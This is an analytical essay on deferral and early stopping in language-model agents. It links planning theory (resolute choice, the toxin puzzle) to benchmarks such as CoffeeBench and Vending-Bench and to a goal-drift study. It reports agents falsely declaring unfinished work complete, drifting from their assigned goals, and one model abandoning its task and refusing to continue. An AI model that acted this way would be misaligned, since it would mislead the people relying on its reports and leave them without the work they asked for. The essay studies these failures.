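FLARE changed the kind of mistake agents made. Most of the remaining failures came from exploring too little or from poor control over when to stop, such as looping or stopping before reaching the answer. Looping and stopping early are relevant here because looping can delay a goal and stopping early abandons it.

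The database agent shows why looking ahead doesn't cure every delay. If each test looks more prudent than migrating, a greedy agent will test every day without ever planning to migrate. Suppose we let it look three days ahead, in the version where delay carries no penalty:

| Tests already run | Migrate today | One test, then migrate | Two tests, then migrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 95 | 96.7 |
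| 1 | 95 | 96.7 | 97.5 |
| 2 | 96.7 | 97.5 | 98 |

The agent now plans to migrate, but every time it replans, the migration is still two days away. It now fails because its planning window keeps moving forward, not because it chooses greedily, but the log is the same in both cases.

### Why agents still need to replan

Refusing to revise a plan can also keep an agent from achieving its goal. Suppose the database agent decides on day 1 to run two tests and migrate on day 3, and the second test shows that the new system deletes accented letters from customers' names. If the agent keeps to its plan, it will damage the records. Blind commitment has a similar fault, since an agent that can't drop an impossible goal may work on it forever.

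Plans can be wrong from the start, too. Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that commits to a whole sequence of actions carries any early misjudgement through to the end, whereas one that replans can correct it. They tested this with GPT-4o mini in ALFWorld, a simulated household where some reasonable-looking actions make a task impossible to finish:

| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Chooses step by step (ReAct) | 61.3% |
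| Searches ahead, commits to the full plan | 73.5% |
| Searches ahead with FLARE, replans every step | 77.8% |

The gap between the last two agents favours replanning, but it is about nine of the 200 tasks and could easily be chance. A model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before acting completed 77.4 per cent without searching ahead in this way or replanning. This result suggests that training can provide much of the benefit of explicit planning, although Wang and colleagues conclude that agents need to plan explicitly when they act.

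An agent could keep most of the advantages of replanning by revising its plan only when it learns something unexpected. The test that exposes the fault with accented letters would justify a new plan, while another passing test wouldn't. In Hutter's example nothing unexpected happens, so the two-step agent would keep the plan it made at step 1, act at step 2 and earn 0.5.

Such a rule requires the agent to record what it expected, because otherwise it can't tell whether a result is a surprise. Language-model agents have particular trouble with this because every step adds new text to their record. The model can easily treat the thirtieth passed test as a reason to reconsider its plan, even though the agent predicted the result before running the test.

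## Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

An agent that keeps yesterday's plan unless something surprises it is at least partly a resolute chooser. Philosophers disagree about whether resolute choice is rational. A smaller version of the self-torturer's dial helps show why, because naive, sophisticated and resolute agents each end up at a different setting.

### Ten settings

Suppose the dial goes from 0 to 10. The agent starts at 0, moves up one setting at a time and can stop at any point, after which the dial locks. If two settings differ by at most 3, the agent ignores the extra pain and prefers the higher one for the money. If they differ by more than 3, it prefers the lower one. Its preferences are therefore cyclic, like the self-torturer's.

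A naive agent considers only the settings it can still reach and assumes that it will follow its plan. At setting 0, it plans to stop at 3, the highest setting that it prefers to every earlier one. At 1, it can no longer return to 0, so by the same reasoning it plans to stop at 4. It keeps raising its planned stopping point until it reaches 7, where it plans to stop at 10, and it does stop there.

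A sophisticated agent works backwards from the top:

- At 7, 8 or 9, it would continue to 10, which is at most three settings away.
- At 6, continuing would mean ending at 10, four settings away, so it would stop.
- At 3, 4 or 5, it would continue to 6.
- At 2, continuing would mean ending at 6, so it would stop.
- At 0 or 1, it would continue to 2.

The agent therefore ends at 2. It would rather end at 3, but it correctly predicts that it would go on from 3 to 6.

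With an eleventh setting, the later stopping point would move from 6 to 7, so the agent would stop at 3 instead of 2. With a twelfth, the stopping points become 8, 4 and 0, and the agent refuses even the first step, although it prefers 1, 2 and 3 to 0. It would never use the added settings, and the settings at the bottom of the dial are unchanged, but the number of settings at the top still determines its choice. The present-biased database agent that counted back from day 31 and migrated on day 4 had the same weakness. If its last possible day had been day 32, it would have migrated on day 5.

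A resolute agent stops where it planned to, but its cyclic preferences don't tell it where that should be. It needs a further rule, such as Carlson's, which here picks 3, however many settings lie above it:

| Top setting | Naive agent ends at | Sophisticated agent ends at | Resolute agent ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| 11 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| 13 | 13 | 1 | 3 |

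The table gives designers a reason not to rely on foresight alone. A sophisticated agent needs a correct forecast of its own choices and a known last step. If someone extends the old database's licence by a day, the agent may act differently this morning for no good reason. In a case like Satan's Apple, there is no last step for the agent to reason back from.

Some philosophers also object that people who plan around their own predicted choices are evading responsibility for them. White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, finds some truth in this but defends such planning, because imperfect agents are responsible for managing themselves and so must allow for the ways they are likely to go wrong. The sophisticated agent does this when it stops at 2 because it expects that it would otherwise continue to 6. But if it could continue to 3 and stop there, its prediction would be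 a poor excuse for not doing so.

### The case for keeping to a plan

When the resolute agent reaches 3, it prefers 4. Only its earlier plan to stop counts against moving, and it is not obvious why that plan should matter to an agent choosing now.

According to White, Quinn answers that a reasonable strategy remains binding if the agent correctly anticipated the facts, including its own later preferences, when it adopted the strategy. At 0, the agent could foresee that it would prefer 4 once it reached 3, and it took that into account when it made its plan.

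McClennen and Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defend resoluteness with a more general argument about how to deliberate. Drawing on the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we can set it out as follows:

1. The best way of deliberating is the one that best serves the agent's concerns.
2. In some situations, an agent that always takes the action that best serves its concerns does worse than one that keeps to plans it did well to adopt.
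3. So the best way of deliberating includes keeping to such plans.
4. An action is rational if the best way of deliberating recommends it.
5. So keeping to a plan can be rational even when another action would now serve the agent's concerns better.

Critics can accept the first three steps and reject the fourth, since acting on a useful disposition may sometimes be terrible. Parfit (2001) imagines someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb to make another person his slave. The victim benefits from becoming someone who ignores threats, because the bomber can tell that threats no longer work and has no reason to keep making them. But in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless the victim gives him a coconut. If acting on a useful disposition is always rational, it is rational for the victim to keep the coconut and die.

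According to Parfit, Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later held instead that it is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better. A victim about to die over a coconut has little reason to believe that.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account by morning if you had the intention. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for failing to drink.

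Most people would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. If you know that you will see it this way, you can hardly intend at midnight to drink. Suppose the money is worth 100 points and the illness loses you 10:

| Agent | Intends to drink | Drinks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Yes | No | 100 |
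| Sophisticated | No | No | 0 |
| Resolute | Yes | Yes | 90 |

The naive agent does best because it wrongly believes at midnight that it will drink. It can't rely on this for long, because after a few such offers its own record would count against that belief.

The resolute agent's 90 points support the second step of the argument, since its way of deliberating serves it better than the sophisticated agent's. It is less clear that drinking is rational when the afternoon comes. Gauthier and McClennen hold that it is, provided you did well to adopt the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement that the self-torturer should resist going one setting further, but no such agreement about drinking the toxin. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele, 1996) criticises both defences of drinking it and examines Kavka's conclusion that reasons for intending to do something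 can differ from reasons for doing it.

At setting 3, the plan still protects the agent from ending up at 10. The plan to drink, however, has no benefit left by the afternoon, because its whole benefit came from having it the night before.

Software could face a similar choice if others can read its plans. Suppose another team will lend the database agent a fast server tonight if the agent's plan includes three hours of clean-up work for that team tomorrow. By tomorrow the agent will have finished with the server. A sophisticated agent that cares only about the migration predicts that it would skip the clean-up, so it can't sincerely plan to do it. A resolute agent can, and it gets the server. Other people can trust a resolute agent's plans, so designers have a reason to want resoluteness even when procrastination isn't a concern.

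### Plans and regret

Agents need settled plans partly because thinking takes time. Bratman (1998), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, adds that they must be able to predict their own actions to organise and coordinate them. These reasons support keeping a plan when the agent has no reason to abandon it, but they don't show what the agent should do when it would now prefer something else.

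In the lecture notes *Strength of Will*, Holton (2009) explains the difficulty with two principles. Bratman's linking principle says that you shouldn't form an intention that you believe you should rationally revise when the time comes. What Holton calls the standard view says that your ranking of options now should depend on how you will rank them when you act. Someone who accepts both principles is a sophisticated chooser and will give in to temptation. Someone who keeps the linking principle but ranks the options as they looked when the resolution was made can resist. Holton objects that this second approach gives too little weight to the person's agency at the time of action and treats people like machines locked into a plan. A software designer might not mind an agent being locked into a plan unless the plan turns out to be wrong.

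Bratman's solution is to add a no-regret condition. An agent should keep to its plan despite a present preference for doing otherwise if, at the end, it would be glad to have kept to the plan and would regret having abandoned it. The condition supports stopping the dial as planned, because an agent that abandons its plan at 3 and continues to 10 will regret it. It doesn't support drinking the toxin, because someone who takes the million dollars without drinking will have nothing to regret.

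According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman later moved away from the idea that agents should act against their present preferences. He suggests that when rationality calls for keeping to a plan, there may be rational pressure on agents to change their preferences.

Holton doubts that regret is the right test and gives the case of Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara. Yuri vows lasting commitment to whichever of them he is with but keeps spending time with both, so all three lose trust. It would clearly be rational for him to keep one commitment, yet doing so would fail the regret test whatever his temperament. If he is contented by nature, he won't regret breaking the commitment, and if he is discontented, he won't be glad to have kept it.

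Yuri's contented temperament probably has a counterpart in software. Suppose a scaffold has the database agent review its own work at the end of each week, and the reviews are favorable whatever the agent did. They would never show regret over another week of testing. A designer who wants to use a no-regret test would have to compare results by a fixed standard, such as the points in the migration example, instead of relying on the agent's reviews.

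### Not reopening the question

A plan can also work by keeping the agent from reconsidering it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman treats as important the cases where people keep a plan out of a habit of not reconsidering it, rather than by deciding to keep it. He considers the habit rational if it serves them well over time. Holton gives resolutions a similar role, which is to stop people from reconsidering when they face temptations they expected when they made the resolution.

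The problem with such accounts, according to Hinchman (2017), is that an intention is supposed to make it rational to follow through even if you would drop it if you reconsidered, yet your view at the time of acting seems to be the one that should count. Hinchman criticises both Bratman and Holton, and suggests that committing yourself involves expecting to be "swept along" later by the story you understand yourself to be living out.

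Bratman limits his defence of habits to try to avoid an objection that the philosopher J. J. C. Smart raised against rules in ethics. Smart argued that someone who keeps a useful rule even when breaking it would clearly do more good seems to worship the rule.

Deliberation can make a language-model agent more likely to abandon its plan. If a scaffold prompts the model before each action to check whether its plan is still the best one, every step is a new chance to drop it. In the marshmallow experiment, agents that had to question themselves were slightly more likely to give up early. A scaffold that gives the model the next step of the plan, and prompts a review only when something goes wrong, is closer to what Bratman and Holton have in mind.

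### When a plan should give way

A resolute agent is merely stubborn if it has no test for when to revise its plan. Quinn's condition gives such a test. If the database agent plans to migrate on day 3 and then finds that the new system deletes accented letters, it may change its plan, because the plan didn't anticipate that fault. Wanting a third test on day 3 is no reason to change the plan, which already took that wish into account. The condition is hard to apply when an agent starts out knowing little. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that a self-torturer at setting 0 can't wisely choose a stopping point. Even if he samples every setting, he doesn't know what it is like to live with such pain, or how it compares with having such wealth. He can only learn this gradually, and he should be able to update his plan as he does.

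One option is to let the agent revise its plan only if what it has learned would have led it to a different plan at the start. Suppose the database agent planned two tests because it believed that each day of delay would lose 1 point, then finds out that a day loses only 0.4 points. The third test is worth about 0.8 points, the fourth 0.5 and the fifth 0.3, so with this knowledge it would have planned four tests at the start. It should therefore run four tests and then migrate. If it has learned nothing new about the losses or the risk, it should migrate on day 3, however attractive another test looks.

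For this to work, the agent has to record both its plan and the reasons for it. Requiring the agent to redo the original calculation with each new fact makes it harder for it to treat another passed test as a reason to wait. But some plans, like the resolute agent's plan to stop at 3, aren't based on a calculation of points, so an agent following one needs another way to tell a relevant fact from an excuse.

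### Goals that no single step completes

Plans may not be the right remedy. Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, ask what is wrong with a self-torturer who plans to stop at setting 25 but stops at 26. She prefers 26 to both 25 and 0, and the pain is still acceptable. Bratman answers that if she abandons her plan, she should expect to continue to the top setting. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational agent has good reason to expect that she won't, because the top setting is plainly unacceptable. White thinks this is a good question but not a refutation, since it only identifies what a theory of plans has to explain.

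Their own solution starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. Such a project has these features:

- Finishing it takes many small actions.
- Leaving out any one of them would not have stopped you from finishing.
- On many occasions when you work on it, you would rather do something else.
- If you had done something else on all those occasions, you would not have finished.
- You would rather work on it at every opportunity than not finish at all.

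A vague project comes with one requirement and many permissions. You must do enough over the whole period to finish acceptably. You may sometimes work on the project even when something else would be better at that moment, and you may also spend many afternoons reading the newspaper. Never working on the project is irrational, even if no single afternoon with the newspaper was. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this top-down irrationality, because a pattern of activity can be irrational even if none of its parts is.

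They contrast such projects with buying milk on a walk home past seven shops. You can skip any of the first six, but if you skip all six, you have to stop at the seventh. A vague project, such as writing a book, has no point at which you have to act, because one more minute of typing never makes the difference between a finished book and an unfinished one.

If the old database's licence expires on day 10, the migration is like buying milk. Once the agent has put it off for nine days, it must migrate on the tenth. With no deadline, the agent has two vague aims, to migrate safely enough and soon enough. Perhaps anything from two to eight tests would satisfy both. The agent may then stop after two, five or seven tests, even if it had planned a different number, but it must stop in or near that range. After 30 tests it has violated this requirement, and we can conclude that without identifying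 which test was the mistake.

The account fits even better if the migration involves moving 2,000 tables and the agent also answers support requests. In any given hour, answering a request may do more good than moving a few tables. The agent is still permitted to move tables in that hour, and it must do so often enough to finish in an acceptable time.

This suggests that a designer should assess the agent's work over a week or a month, not one action at a time. But it gives the agent little help in deciding what to do this morning. Tenenbaum and Raffman say that people who take a break from writing a memo to browse the web need no method for stopping, because they "simply do stop" with enough time left to finish the memo. An agent that has run 30 tests in a row evidently doesn't stop on its own in this way.

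White makes a related criticism. Suppose you are writing an article, which is a vague project, when a nearby nuclear plant starts leaking. Staying at your desk would considerably shorten your life, and you could easily finish the article elsewhere. You clearly have no permission to stay, so the account needs a rule for when permissions apply. A natural rule is that you must take an option that greatly advances one project if passing up the alternative makes no appreciable difference to any other project. But this rule would require the self-torturer to take the money every time.

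Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a self-torturer with amnesia. At each step he has forgotten the previous ones, thinks his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect further offers. He seems rational even if he ends in agony. A language model is in a similar position if it starts each morning without a log and with no sign that there will be another morning. The requirement to finish can't guide its choices, so the designer has to build that requirement into the scaffold that keeps the log.

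### Are vague projects only heaps?

In *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, Elson argues that we need no special permissions, because ordinary maximising never required the agent to continue for ever. He begins with a shepherd who wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, and has ten hours until nightfall. Once the shepherd starts, he can't stop. A cairn needs exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 points. Each stone takes half an hour to move and loses him 4 points, because he misses a television programme.

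| Starts after | Stones by nightfall | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 20 | 120 |
| 2.5 hours | 15 | 140 |
| 3 hours | 14 | −56 |

Waiting another half hour is better only until 2.5 hours have passed. Now suppose that it is vague how many stones make a cairn. Since 20 stones make a cairn and 5 don't, having one stone fewer must matter at some point, even if nobody can say where. So waiting can't always be better for the shepherd, even though it may seem that one stone fewer never matters.

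Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that the self-torturer's puzzle is a version of the sorites paradox, because she has to decide at each step whether a little more pain is worth the money, not where a category such as "cairn" ends. Elson replies that this comparison can be vague too. At some steps the extra pain is clearly worth the money and at others it clearly isn't, but between them is a zone where it is unclear whether her life has reached its best point. Elson concludes that she should stop somewhere in that zone and that it doesn't matter where.

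*Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), a philosophy blog post, questions whether people have vague projects. It calls it strange to aim at some vague level of sufficiency when writing a book, and holds that such aims are graded. Graded aims fit the points in the database example, where safer and sooner are always better to some degree. They fit less well when an agent gets its goal in words, such as "migrate reasonably soon", because someone who writes that may have no exact trade-off in mind.

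Elson's solution requires the trade-off to get worse along the way, and Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a case where it doesn't. Suppose each cigarette gives a smoker 1 point of pleasure and has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a fatal disease. If the disease is worse than losing 10,000 points, the smoker shouldn't smoke even one cigarette. If it is less bad, the smoker should accept every cigarette offered. Smoking a few and then quitting is never the best choice, though it seems sensible. A defender of standard theory can insist on this result, but Elson's zone doesn't explain why quitting after a few cigarettes seems sensible.

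Budolfson raises another difficulty. Suppose a person begins exactly at the best setting, knows it, and gets a single chance to go one step further for $10,000. Taking the money may still seem reasonable, because the gain is noticeable and the loss is not. If so, it can be rational to prefer the next setting even when there is a best place to stop. A defender of standard theory would answer that a tiny mistake is still a mistake, and that repeating the same reasoning leads to agony. Elson leaves unsolved the part of the original puzzle about how refusing $10,000 could be justified if the next setting really feels no different.

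For the database agent, Elson's approach can work even with rough figures. Suppose the company knows only that each day's delay loses between 0.4 and 2 points. The best number of tests is then between one and four, and a fifth is a mistake at any figure in that range. An agent that reconsiders every morning, and runs another test whenever the figures leave room for doubt, will stop after four. If a day's delay actually loses 2 points, the agent ends with 90 points, compared with the best possible 93 and about 40 after 30 tests.

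## Deferral and early stopping in long agent runs

The database agent and its thirty tests are invented, but a real language model has done something similar. In the first edition of CoffeeBench, from June 2026, Sugiura and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 run a simulated coffee roaster. The model wrote sensible assessments of the business but almost stopped running it, and spent much of its time waiting for the next day.

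### Idle drift in a coffee business

CoffeeBench has six firms (two farmers, two roasters and two retailers), each run by its own AI agent. They negotiate and trade with one another for 90 simulated days. The model under test runs one of the roasters, and its score is the firm's net income at the end. An agent can end its working day at any point by choosing to wait for the next one. Waiting is free, but a roaster pays $30 a day in fixed costs whether it trades or not.

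Claude Haiku 4.5 traded at first in all three runs, then went idle on days 26, 66 and 25. On average, it did nothing but wait on about 40 of the 90 days, while most other models had no such days. It lost $630 on average, compared with $2,765 for a program that only waited.

The $630 loss understates the harm from the idleness. The agent lost about $1,200 to fixed costs over 40 idle days, so it must have made roughly $570 on the other 50. If it had kept trading at that rate, it would have finished about $1,000 ahead. In two runs, the drift also began about two weeks before a festival that tripled consumer demand, and the agent's instructions had included a demand calendar.

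On average, the drift began 51 days before the end of the run, so the agent must still have done something on at least one day in five. Sugiura and colleagues ran these tests with the models' reasoning switched off or set to a minimum, and they did not determine what caused the drift.

Things looked better in the November 2026 edition. Claude Haiku 5.5, a later model in the same line, earned about $5,000, and all eight models did better than the waiting program. But too much had changed for a clean comparison. Coffee now expired, suppliers differed in reliability, and the weather affected demand. The agents worked in a computer terminal, where the best of them wrote memos or trading scripts. The main results also used each model's highest reasoning effort, which made a large difference for some models:

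| Model | Reasoning effort | Actions in 90 days, excluding waits | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Highest | 772 | $5,040 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 209 | −$543 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Highest | 856 | $15,925 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 282 | $3,705 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Highest | 968 | $3,559 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Low | 621 | $5,559 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Highest | 766 | −$210 |
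| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,106 | $4,164 |

Six of the eight models earned less at low effort. Claude Haiku 5.5 took only 2.3 actions a day and lost money, as we would expect if minimal reasoning had contributed to the idle drift in June. However, Kimi K3.1 Pro earned more while doing less, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took more actions at low effort. These two exceptions could be due to chance, since there were three runs per setting and the runs differed widely.

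The totals don't show whether Claude Haiku 5.5 spread its 209 actions evenly or stopped partway. The number of times a model chose to wait doesn't show this either, because an incoming offer or message can wake an agent that has ended its day, and the agent then has to choose to wait again. At its highest effort, Claude Haiku 5.5 waited 128 times in 90 days, more than any other model. To find out whether it stopped early, someone would have to go through the published logs and count the days on which the agent only waited.

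### Shares that nobody sold

An agent can also leave a goal undone by continuing to pursue a temporary aim after it has served its purpose. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues had models manage shares for an imaginary investment firm. The main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the firm invested in. As a step towards this, the agent had to maximise profit for between 2 and 64 simulated quarters, until the firm's assets passed a set amount. Its instructions were to sell its high-emission shares at that point, and it had ten quarters to return to the main goal.

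Arike and colleagues compared each agent with one that had pursued only the emissions goal, and scored two kinds of drift:

- Drift by action is the shortfall in the share of available money that the agent put into low-emission companies. If the comparison agent invested 80 per cent of its money this way and the tested agent 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.
- Drift by inaction is the excess of high-emission shares in the final portfolio. If these made up 60 per cent of the tested agent's portfolio and 10 per cent of the comparison agent's, the score is 0.5.

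These names don't quite match the ordinary distinction between acting and not acting. When an agent left its money uninvested, Arike and colleagues scored this as drift by action, because they had repeatedly reminded it to invest and regarded saving the money as a choice.

Drift by inaction was consistently larger than drift by action. Without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost exactly the right shares, but it kept more of the wrong ones the longer it had first pursued profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted by action in 240 runs. It drifted noticeably by inaction, with a score of 0.72, only in the hardest version, where it first pursued profit for 64 quarters and then faced pressure from emails and news articles to continue.

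At the end of each run, the agents had to state the goal they were following. Without outside pressure, those that had drifted nearly always stated a mixture of the two goals. With pressure, some stated profit alone, which suggests they had abandoned the original goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated the emissions goal every time, even in the version where it kept most of the shares it should have sold. Keeping the shares while still stating the goal looks more like deferral than abandonment, though the agent may have overlooked them.

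The experiment used models from 2024, so its rates are weak evidence about current models. The difference between the two scores matters more here, because a monitor that checked only what the agents bought would have missed most of the problem.

### Waiting at the vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simpler business to run. Each agent started with $500 and a vending machine that had a fee of $2 a day. It had to order stock, fill the machine, set prices and collect the money. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent couldn't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Each model had five runs.

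On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best but stopped after 102 days, about four-fifths of the way through. At times, OpenAI's o3-mini only moved on to the next day, without restocking the machine or writing to suppliers. Its net worth levelled off and then fell, because it made no sales and still had to pay the fee.

Backlund and Petersson also varied the fee for GPT-4o mini, and removing it didn't increase sales. The agent seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day instead of working towards a sale. The earlier theory predicts something like this, since an agent that loses nothing by waiting has no reason to act today. But five runs of a weak model don't provide much evidence, and the agent did lose something by waiting, because it used up messages that it could have used for selling.

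A higher daily fee didn't improve GPT-4o mini's performance. At $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. A penalty for delay can give an agent a reason to act, but it can also bankrupt an agent that is slow for other reasons.

Current models face a harder version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The agent now runs its business for a full simulated year, deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, and is scored on its final bank balance. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in results reported in August 2026 in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*. An agent that waited for most of the year would be unlikely to earn that much, but a final balance does not show whether the agent was idle for a few weeks. The rules have also changed too much to compare this balance with the 2025 results.

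### Closing the business by mistake

Some of the Vending-Bench agents gave up, usually after the same misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. The agent tried to fill the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived, and got an error. It treated the error as a crisis instead of waiting for the delivery notice or checking again later.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misread the rules and believed ten days without sales would end the business. It announced that the business had closed, reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to go on, although it still had most of its $500. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its money. Gemini 2.0 Flash also declared that its business had failed, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked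 the machine and made some sales.

In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages announcing that it would now move on to the next day, but the day never ended because it typed the command as ordinary text instead of using the tool. The messages alone look like procrastination, but the agent had lost the ability to carry out its choices, at least for that run, so the repetition is not evidence that it preferred to delay.

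### Declaring unfinished work complete

Developers who give agents large tasks have described a less obvious form of early stopping, in which an agent reports that a project is finished when it isn't. Suppose the database agent has to move 2,000 tables and is instructed to continue until every table has passed a check. It moves 1,400 tables, notes that 600 haven't passed, decides this is a good place to stop and calls the migration complete.

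In 2026, users reported that agents running Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave poor reasons for stopping, skipped large parts of the work, or stopped after confirming that the condition for stopping hadn't been met. This happened most on big tasks that nobody had divided into smaller ones, and often after a stretch with little progress. Agents that were made to continue often got further.

A false report of completion can spread when several agents share their notes. One agent finishes its own part and writes that the whole project is in good shape. The next agent reads this and searches less carefully for remaining work, even when it finds signs that something is missing.

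These accounts come from everyday use, so we can't tell from them how often agents stop early or what would have happened under other conditions. Users also reported the opposite fault in Opus 4.6, which sometimes started work nobody had asked for. Stopping sooner is sometimes the right choice, since coding agents have written a correct fix partway through a run and then overwritten it.

### What failure counts leave out

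Studies that classify failures on long tasks might seem to offer the missing frequencies. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. A language model then assigned the failures to seven categories:

| Failures that arise as the agent works (72.5%) | Failures from the agent's design (27.5%) |
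|---|---|
| Misreading the environment | Running out of memory |
| Misunderstanding the instructions | Forgetting an earlier constraint |
| Planning badly | Making false assumptions |
| Carrying earlier errors forward | |

The model's labels seem fairly reliable. Their agreement with a human's labels for the same 40 failed runs was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between two human experts was 0.61.

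None of the seven categories covers waiting too long or stopping too soon, so the percentages don't show how often either happens. An idle agent would probably count as a bad planner. Wang and colleagues used that category for two agents that passed messages back and forth indefinitely, because the agents' plan had no check for when to stop. An agent that left a task half done could fall into almost any category, depending on what the judge thought the cause was.

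Wang and colleagues measure a task's length by the fewest actions a perfect agent would need. This is useful for analyzing idleness because it separates the length of the task from how long an agent takes. If buying headphones requires eight actions and an agent takes 50 because it keeps failing at one of them, it is failing at a short task. Likewise, the database migration doesn't become a longer task because the agent spends a month testing.

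### Which cases count as procrastination

A procrastination-like failure has to pass the step, run and news tests: defensible choices, a foreseeably worse run, and no news that explains it.

| Case | Step test | Run test | News test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 idles in CoffeeBench | Unclear | Pass | Probably pass |
| GPT-4o mini waits when there is no daily fee | Unclear | Pass | Probably pass |
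| o3-mini has spells of waiting | Unclear | Pass | Unclear |
| Trading agents keep high-emission shares | Fail | Pass | Pass, unless emails pressed for profit |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet closes its vending business | Pass, given its beliefs | Fail, given its beliefs | Fail |
| Agents declare unfinished work complete | Usually fail | Pass | Usually pass |

None of these cases clearly passes all three. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes closest. Its instructions made net income the standard, and waiting for weeks was predictably a poor way to earn it. Other models kept trading under the same rules, so the market hadn't collapsed, though Haiku's own firm might have run into trouble.

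The step test is harder to settle. Waiting a day can be sensible for a roaster, because roasting and delivery each take a day. Claude Haiku 4.5's written assessments sounded reasonable, but that isn't enough to pass the test. A researcher could check each note in which the agent said it would buy or sell to see whether it then did. If the agent kept expecting to trade the next day and kept waiting instead, it was behaving like a naive chooser. If its notes never led to any particular action, they may have had little to do with its choices.

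GPT-4o mini's waiting resembles the version of the database example in which delay has no penalty. To pass the step test, the agent would have to expect to start selling later. Backlund and Petersson describe it as stuck in loops, which suggests that it may not have expected to.

The trading agents fail the step test because their instructions told them to sell, and keeping the shares for another quarter did nothing for the emissions goal. An agent that declares a job complete after finding that the stopping condition hasn't been met fails for a similar reason. Stopping violates its instructions at that moment, so we can find the mistake without looking at the whole run.

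Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business because it thought it had learned that its supplier had failed to deliver and the business was about to end. Closing could have been reasonable if this had been true, but the model believed it without checking. An agent with perfectly consistent preferences and an accurate forecast of its own choices could make the same serious mistake.

### Do agents copy themselves?

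A language model continues the text it is given. If that text records the same action many times, the model may repeat the action because it fits the pattern, regardless of the goal. This would explain why an idle agent stays idle. Arike and colleagues tested the idea by changing what their agents could see.

In one test, researchers cleared the agent's history at the end of the profit phase but kept its shares and instructions. Drift no longer rose with the length of that phase, so the cause was the history, not the difficulty of managing a larger portfolio.

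The researchers also tested whether the length of the history alone caused the drift, since a longer history pushes the instructions further back. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length, made of one repeated word fragment. Drift scores were substantially lower than with a real history, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's drift by inaction.

In a third test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced everything the agent had done with a meaningless sentence. An agent that copied this pattern couldn't use its tools and would get the highest possible drift score. Scores rose with the number of meaningless replies, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. But most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and they call the result only suggestive.

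GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted more when it continued from one that GPT-4o mini had written. Large gaps between the two models remained, so the history a model continues from can't be the whole explanation.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026), in *BioBlue*, found similar behaviour in much simpler tasks. In one, the agent had to keep a number close to a target for 100 steps by adding to it, while random changes pushed it up or down. Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini often handled such tasks well for tens of steps, but in many runs they then fell into repetitive patterns or drove the number far beyond the target despite growing penalties. At that point, the history filled only a small part of their context windows. The paper concludes that the models learned from the history to repeat their actions instead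 of learning from the consequences. Since the agents saw their full history at every step, these runs can't show how they would have behaved without it.

Imitation explains the later part of idle drift better than its start. By day 25, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a history of trading, so an agent that copied its past should have kept trading. Something else must have led to the first few idle days. They may have been ordinary days when the agent had nothing to do until a delivery arrived.

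An agent that only occasionally starts waiting can still spend many days idle if each wait makes another more likely. Suppose an active agent has a good reason to wait on one day in 20. If waiting doesn't affect its choice the next day, it waits on four or five days out of 90. But if it has a 95 per cent chance of waiting again after each day of waiting, it waits on about 40 days out of 90 on average. The rates are invented, and although the second total matches Claude Haiku 4.5's, other causes could produce the same number.

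### Token budgets and training against loops

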